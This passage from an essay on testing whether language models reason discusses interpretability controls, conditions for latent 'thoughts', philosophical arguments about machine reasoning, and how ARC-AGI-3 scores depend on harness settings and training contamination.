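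Another precaution is to compare the effect of removing the suspected components with the effect of removing similar ones, since damaging any part of a model might make it worse. The second protocol selected eight of the model's 784 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, because they seemed to support copying. It then tested them on 256 prompts that were not used in the selection. Removing the eight heads weakened the model's preference for the right answer much more than removing matched heads from the same layers did.

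Averages can hide what happens on individual prompts. In the GPT-2 task, the aim was to choose heads whose removal would reduce Bob's lead over Alice by a fixed amount. A group of heads whose removal always reduces the lead by one unit has the same average effect as a group whose removal has no effect on half the prompts and reduces the lead by two units on the rest. Methods that predicted average effects more accurately did not reliably choose better groups. In one experiment, the best method missed the target by 0.833 on average, while removing no heads missed it by 0.750. A component with a large average effect may therefore have no role in many of the answers that a claim about process covers.

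### Four conditions for an internal "thought"

A tester can also apply the necessary-condition method to internal states. Some models replace part of their written chain of thought with vectors, lists of numbers that they feed back into themselves. Developers claim that these vectors serve the same function as the written steps. Seddik and Fard (2026) derive four conditions from such claims in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*. Let x be the question, u the reasoning written so far, v the text that follows, and T the vector that replaces u. X and Y are the question and the output treated as random quantities, and I(A; B) is the information that A carries about B.

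- Causality: P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T). The model continues in the same way from the vector as from the text.
- Minimality: T has the smallest I(X; T) for which I(T; Y) ≥ I₀. The vector keeps what the output needs and drops the rest of the question.
- Separability: if two outputs differ in meaning, some projection φ (a simple mapping) puts their vectors more than a margin δ apart, so that d(φ(T₁), φ(T₂)) > δ.
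- Stability: outputs with the same meaning have approximately the same vector, and some function q recovers from the question's vector how probable each possible meaning is.

Seddik and Fard prove that the strongest forms of these conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a "valid" space of thoughts. But they define "valid" themselves, so the proof does not show that reasoning requires any of the conditions.

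Their other proofs suggest that it does not. To show that no condition follows from the other three, they take a model that meets all four and alter its vectors so that it fails one. They break minimality by appending a code that identifies the question, and stability by appending a mark that shows whether the output ends with a space. The model ignores both additions and answers exactly as before. Attaching a number that a model never reads cannot stop it from reasoning. Separability fails when every finished answer gets the same vector, but by then the model has nothing left to work out.

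Causality is more plausibly a necessary condition, though only for the narrower conclusion that the reasoning takes place in the vector. If replacing the vector makes no difference to what follows, the reasoning does not take place there. Requiring the vector to have exactly the same effect as the written steps is too strict, because a model might reason better in vectors than in words and then continue differently.

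The audit covered six methods of producing such vectors. Three need no extra training, and Seddik and Fard tried them on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. All three failed all four conditions. The other three methods train small models to use vectors. CODI and SIM-CoT failed only minimality, and CoLaR failed both minimality and causality.

The controls make the causality failures convincing. The researchers measured how much of the written reasoning's effect a vector recovered, on a scale from zero (no reasoning text) to 100 per cent (the text itself). For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one method recovered 34.2 per cent, but a vector from a different question recovered 34.1 per cent and random numbers recovered 31.0 per cent. Almost none of the recovered effect therefore came from reasoning about the question.

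The other verdicts need more care because every measure is a proxy for something nobody can calculate. The researchers measured minimality by asking the model to give the answer, or restate the question, from the vector, and it could do little of either. The vectors may have contained little information, or the model may have been unable to put what they contained into words. For stability, the researchers tested only whether a vector showed that a question had several possible answers. They did not measure whether differently worded answers with the same meaning share a vector, so CODI and SIM-CoT passed only half of the stability condition. The results for the untrained methods are averages, and on two of the five models a single step of one method slightly beat the baseline for stability.

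### What does an internal state mean?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that internal methods are too fragile to establish beliefs, desires or intentions without behavioural evidence. One of their examples is the search for an internal marker of truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it did not generalise to negated sentences. Later researchers found signals that generalise better, so the problem may be partly due to early methods.

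A second problem is that the statements researchers label as true are mostly also ones that experts believe and that appear often in respectable texts. A probe can match the labels perfectly by tracking truth, expert belief or frequency, so better probes will not solve this problem. The researcher has to find statements for which these properties differ, just as the tester needed a file with a limit of 20 degrees to expose a model that always assumed 8.

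Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for a practical purpose. A nurse may think a vaccine is probably fine but discard it as spoiled because a mistake would be serious. If the stakes were lower, she would use it on the same evidence. To tell the two attitudes apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what changes. A probe could be part of that experiment, but researchers would still have to vary both.

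Even a causal result can support opposite readings. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, researchers traced how candidate words for the end of the line influenced the text before it. A rejected candidate also had some influence, which the philosopher Williams took as evidence that the model had not committed to a plan in the way people do. Friedman and Duede replied that people also keep a fallback in mind and let it shape what they do. They disagree about what an intention is, and more tracing would not resolve that.

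They propose instead to study behaviour across many conversations, tools and prompts, borrowing Mayo's idea of a severe test. But when they apply that idea to models, they ask for situations in which missing behaviour almost certainly means a missing capability. This requires a high true-pass rate but does not reduce the false-pass rate.

One of Friedman and Duede's examples has the same limitation. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated opinions and their choices both shifted after long reading or debate. Friedman and Duede say that this result can be stated without supposing that the models have beliefs. That is an advantage when deciding whether to trust a model in a long conversation, but it doesn't help determine whether the model revises beliefs. They accept that internal research has value, and their case is strongest as advice to study behaviour first, to find what needs explaining,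 and then to test the explanations with internal experiments.

### How far does the false-pass rate fall?

Suppose a system passes the hoop test with the rates used before, which raises an even prior to 0.61. Suppose also that, among systems that pass it, 80 per cent of those with the process and 20 per cent of those without it pass an internal test. Requiring a system to pass both tests lowers the false-pass rate from 0.60 to 0.12 and the true-pass rate from 0.95 to 0.76. A system that passes both has a probability of 0.86 of having the process, while one that passes only the hoop test still has a probability of 0.28. If every system that passes the hoop test also passes the internal test, the probability stays at 0.61.

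Nobody knows these rates for large language models, but researchers can try their methods on networks whose workings they know. Millière and Buckner describe RASP, a programming language whose programs can be translated directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A tester could build one network that compares the reading with the stated limit and another that always applies 8 degrees, then check whether her internal test tells them apart. Success would not guarantee that the test works on a network nobody designed, with billions more parameters.

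In principle, full access to the weights removes the difficulties that Moore and Block raised. Moore's experimenter could not open the machine, but someone with the weights can calculate what the model will do with any input, and would find Block's table if there were one. However, the full calculation is too long to explain anything, so researchers have to summarise it as a simpler algorithm, and several summaries may fit the finite number of swaps they have tried. If 95 per cent of the swaps have the predicted effect, the other 5 per cent may be noise or may come from a shortcut that the model uses on certain files.

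Outsiders usually cannot look inside the strongest models, because developers keep the weights private. Millière and Buckner noted in 2024 that evidence from interventions was sorely lacking for models such as GPT-4.

Even a complete and correct summary would leave some disputes open. Levesque would count a network that combines rotations as adding, but there is no comparable agreement about what counts as weighing evidence. Two people could accept the same account of how a model reached its verdict on the vaccine, including every internal value, and still disagree about whether it had weighed any evidence.

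## What may be said about reasoning in language models on this evidence?

Researchers who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether language models reason. They disagree about how much follows from the way developers build and train the models, and about what the word "reasoning" means.

### Does the training settle the question?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that common definitions of reasoning do not fit language models. Most of these definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. But developers train a language model to match the probabilities with which tokens follow one another in a collection of texts, and nothing in that training forces the model's output to be logical.

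Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a text x of limited length and returns a probability for every possible next token. When a model seems to reason, he thinks, its kernel is approximately invariant in two ways:

- Transformation invariance: for every change t that preserves the logic of the text, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) is at most ε.
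- Inferential invariance: if y follows from x by a given rule, then κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose a model reads the file about the overheated vaccine and gives "no" a probability of 0.97 and "yes" 0.03. After a paraphrase, it gives them 0.93 and 0.07. The distance between the two distributions is 0.04, so ε must be at least 0.04, and δ must be at least 0.07 to cover both versions. A model that ignored its input would have an ε of zero, so ε means little without δ.

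These measures resemble the signatures that testers look for when they reword a problem. Højer says the measures would show only how stable the kernel is. He prefers to call what models do "inference", in the statistician's sense of getting from data to a prediction. He can point to models that break simple logical rules, as in the puzzle about Alice's brothers, and to how much their apparent reasoning depends on the right training data.

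However, a Markov kernel can also reason. Any program that reads a limited text and returns probabilities is a kernel, including one that finds the thermometer reading, compares it with the limit and gives the correct word a probability of 1. The term describes a program's input and output, not what happens in between. The training goal doesn't settle what a network learns either. Developers trained the clock-arithmetic networks only to give correct sums, but the networks learned a general procedure. Højer himself says that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, and he plans to study this by training small ones on artificial data. His argument is a good reason not to infer logical thought from text that looks logical, but it doesn't show that the thought is absent.

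Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, compares the dispute to the one over behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and rewards. Its critics had to show that these were not enough to explain what people do. Roitblat argues that we already know a sufficient cause of a language model's behaviour, the statistical relations it has learned between tokens, and should therefore add a cognitive process to the explanation only if the behaviour requires one.

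Roitblat also uses a distinction that Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948. Some scientific terms only summarise observations, as electrical resistance summarises the relation between voltage and current. Others, such as "electron", refer to something that supposedly exists and explains the observations. If "reasoning" just means doing well on reasoning tests, it is like resistance and cannot explain the scores. A reasoning process could explain them, but the scores alone don't establish that there is one. Roitblat imagines two people who pass the bar exam, one who knows the law from studying it and another who knows no law and has memorised the answers.

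In Roitblat's main example, he asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it replied that they weigh the same. He found thousands of web pages that ask about a pound of each, but only one with his version, posted after the model's training. The familiar wording probably produced the answer, much as people answer "two" when asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah.

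The claim that we already know a sufficient cause is the weak point. A complete list of a model's weights is enough to produce its behaviour, and so is a complete description of the neurons in a brain, but neither shows whether the system compares two numbers. Gilestro (2026) makes this objection in *The Mimicry Trap* to everyone who argues that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. Roitblat claims in a later essay, *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, that a model has to learn each association between a context and a token independently. The clock-arithmetic networks are a counterexample, because they learned to do sums that were not in their training data.

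The same essay lists abilities that Roitblat considers "necessary for intelligence, but not sufficient", including analogy, counterfactual reasoning and finding new theories of physics. Most people never find a new theory of physics, so that ability can't be necessary for an individual to be intelligent. One reader responded by asking Gemini Flash whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name if blood were blue and the atmosphere scattered red light more than blue, and the model correctly said yes. Roitblat could reply that a pass proves little, and the reader admits that the question might have been in the training data. But anyone who says that language models cannot handle counterfactuals has to explain such answers.

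### When is "real" reasoning an idle posit?

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who works on insects, defines intelligence by function, as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, especially new ones, through flexible behaviour. He combines the evidence with Bayes' rule. If I is the claim that a system is intelligent, B the evidence from its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism, then

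P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I)

Some critics accept all of B and M but deny that the system has real intelligence. In effect, they add a hidden property E. If the evidence is equally probable with and without E, no observation can help determine whether the system has it. Gilestro compares E to the ether and vital force, which scientists gave up. Electrons are also invisible, but they affect what we should expect to observe.

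He therefore asks critics what would change their minds. Their answer should describe a test that somebody could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and be fixed before the results arrive. He thinks critics who can give such an answer are doing science. He also accepts that people can legitimately doubt whether a model's symbols refer to anything or whether the model has goals of its own, and he makes no claim about consciousness.

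Claims about processes can still be tested under this argument, because new questions can distinguish some rival processes and internal interventions can distinguish others, such as Books B and C. Positing a form of reasoning would be idle only if no new question or internal intervention could reveal it.

The demand for equal standards is more doubtful. As in the haiku exam, the same answers can justify less confidence in a model than in a pupil. A tester who treats the two differently for this reason is consistent, because she uses the same formula with different false-pass rates. Gilestro's view allows this, because he accepts that how a system came about is evidence. He also argues that nobody could build Block's table of conversations, but this rules out only one rival explanation, and the smaller shortcuts remain possible.

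### What if there is nothing inside to find?

Under the view of construct validity that Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. If reasoning does not exist as an internal attribute, a test cannot verify that a model has it.

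Freiesleben considers it "overly restrictive" to stop talking about measuring reasoning in models, and returns to an account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They held that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. For example, psychologists expect people's reasoning scores to rise with their working memory scores and to be unrelated to their emotional intelligence scores. A tester can give many models all three tests and check whether the scores are related in the same way. Freiesleben argues that if reasoning has a real causal structure, it will produce such correlations, so finding them is at least necessary for the network to be adequate.

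That condition has its own auxiliary assumption, that the models differ in how well they reason. If they were all equally good, the remaining differences in their scores would be noise and would not correlate with anything. The opposite problem is more likely in practice, because larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores may rise together whatever processes they use. Even with a perfect fit, we would learn only about differences between models, not how one model reached its verdict on one box of vaccine.

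Freiesleben's doubt applies mainly to reasoning as a broad ability. Whether a model compares two numbers in a file is a much narrower question, and researchers have answered similar questions for small networks.

### One answer, three verdicts

In the earlier item, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros for mowing the lawn, and nobody has mown it. If a model says that we cannot tell whether Paul got the money, it may pass or fail depending on what the tester means by reasoning.

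| Definition | What a reasoner has to do here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By function: it draws only conclusions that the premises guarantee | Decline to conclude anything about the money | Pass |
| By human likeness: it draws the conclusions that people draw | Conclude that Paul did not get the money | Fail |
| By mechanism: it checks whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false | Decline, and do so because of that check | Undecided |

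A tester would have to look inside the model to settle the third row, or find items on which the check and the alternatives to it lead to different answers. The first row depends on which function the tester has in mind. If the function of reasoning is to help a listener work out what Mary meant, the model has failed by the standard of function too.

Højer's definition concerns mechanism, Gilestro's concerns function, and the claim made for Centaur concerned human likeness. The same answer may therefore count as reasoning by one of these standards and not by another, even when the facts are agreed. A tester who chooses her definition after seeing the answer can pick whichever gives the verdict she wants, so she should state both the definition and the pass mark before seeing the answer.

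### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known attempt to say in advance what a pass would mean. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first version, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, used coloured-grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group gave to people and models. Each puzzle had its own rule, so that remembering the answer to one would not help with another.

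Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet wrote that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He added that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

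*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version as a way of identifying what remains necessary for AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the system plays unfamiliar games on a grid and has to work out the rules and the goal without being told either. The designers let a program play at random for up to a million steps to check that it could not win any level after the first. They also rejected a game as too similar to another if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

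People solved every game, while every leading model tested in March 2026 scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, capped at 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent, so a very low score can result from solving a level slowly as well as from failing it.

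The scores then rose quickly. They also depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.25% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% |
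| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, maximum reasoning effort | 98.6% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. One of OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so these two figures probably do not come from the same comparison. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because they were not made for the test and every customer could use them. He would not have accepted a harness that contained knowledge of the games. With a harness of that kind, Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1 per cent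 on a game the harness's builders knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that set-up.

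Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". This shows that the harness can matter more than the setting. It does not show that Astra solved the games without reasoning, because the setting controls only how much the model works through before it acts.

### Moved goalposts?

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Gilestro counts it as a warning sign when critics change their criteria after a machine has met them, but ARC Prize does not seem to have done so here. Chollet had given the same warning about the first version of the benchmark in 2024, and according to ARC Prize, it said at the launch of the third version that a full score would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which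 limits the claim to performance on that test.

ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. This makes success a necessary condition for AGI, which is consistent with denying that it is sufficient. ARC Prize writes that Astra "clears this bar", although its score in the standard set-up was well below 100 per cent.

The complaint is more reasonable when applied to the whole series. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human abilities "definitionally a moving target", which new versions have to follow. Passing any one version therefore could not show that AGI had arrived. Chollet's 2024 criterion could, but it requires that creating a suitable task be impossible, which no number of failed attempts can prove. The foundation could give Gilestro the runnable test he demands if it specified how many designers must fail to create such a task and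 how long they must have tried.

ARC Prize had also predicted that an AI might solve a game but would need many more actions than a person, and it reports that this was wrong. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but disputes the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that it is AGI. He says the key question is how robust its abilities are, and he suspects it will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Others could test this, though he doesn't say how many problems would be too many for the system to count as AGI.

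The lower of Astra's two headline scores may be more useful than the higher one as evidence about process. In the standard set-up, the model carried information forward in notes that people can read. It wrote out the rules of a game in a compact code of its own and listed, in order, the changes it planned to make to each mechanism. These notes probably helped it to play, because it could not rely on hidden reasoning from earlier moves. With the adapter, it could rely on that reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore a better demonstration of what Astra can do but gives outsiders less evidence of how it does it.

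### Why published signatures lose force

When developers train their models on tasks like those in a published test, systems without the process may learn a shortcut, which raises the false-pass rate. If that rate rises from 5 to 60 per cent, a doubly decisive test becomes a hoop test: a pass is much weaker evidence for the process, but a failure is still strong evidence against it. If the training also helps systems with the process, so that 99 per cent of them pass instead of 95, a failure is even stronger evidence and lowers a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.02.

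*ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen even when the test items are secret. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the secret ones is new to the model. The foundation believes this happened to the first two versions of its test, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites an answer in which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours the test assigns to those numbers. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much the model's score depended on practice.

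In the forum thread *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, one participant argues that o3's score meant something different from earlier models' scores because o3 had practised on such puzzles and the earlier models had not. The participant accepts that people also learn from practice, but adds that o3 needed people to arrange its training. Gilestro thinks it unfair to dismiss a machine's success just because it learned from examples, since mathematicians also learn from problems like the ones they later solve. He does not object to checking whether particular answers were in the training data.

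A pass is still evidence if the model has practised, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A model that has practised on thousands of vaccine files with different limits and readings may well have learned to compare each reading with its limit, because no simpler rule would fit all the files. The tester then needs items outside the practised range to see how far the skill extends.

Unsolved problems are harder to prepare for. Gilestro describes a system built on Gemini Deep Think that worked through 700 open conjectures from a list of Paul Erdős's problems. It found apparently new solutions to five, and mathematicians checked them. The system is unlikely to have recalled complete solutions to those five, but its developers still searched its reasoning for signs of unconscious borrowing.

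### Three sentences for a report

Claims of absence age as well. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for these two models. A report that concluded from this that language models cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game would have been out of date by July. The scores themselves are still correct, because they belong to particular models in a particular set-up. After a failure, a careful report could say:

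In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up. This is evidence against the claim that it could learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people under those conditions.

This names the model, the set-up and the date, and does not say "cannot". It also limits the conclusion to efficiency, because the scoring rule gives very little credit for slow success. After a pass, the report could say:

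In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning. We would expect this of a system that infers rules and goals, but the score does not show how it found them.

A writer who reports that a model passed a test should also list the shortcuts she knows the test blocked, because how much a pass tells us depends on which ones were blocked. In Astra's case, she could list random play, but she could list practice on similar games only if OpenAI had published what Astra was trained on.

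Zhang and Li's experiment with hidden gene names gave a mixed result:

In tests published in 2026, Claude agents followed altered data in 58 per cent of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93 per cent when they could not. This suggests that they can follow such data, but not reliably when the names are visible.

The word "can" is justified because the agents did it repeatedly. The wording leaves open whether they ignored the evidence in the other runs, because some agents may have had good reason to distrust it.
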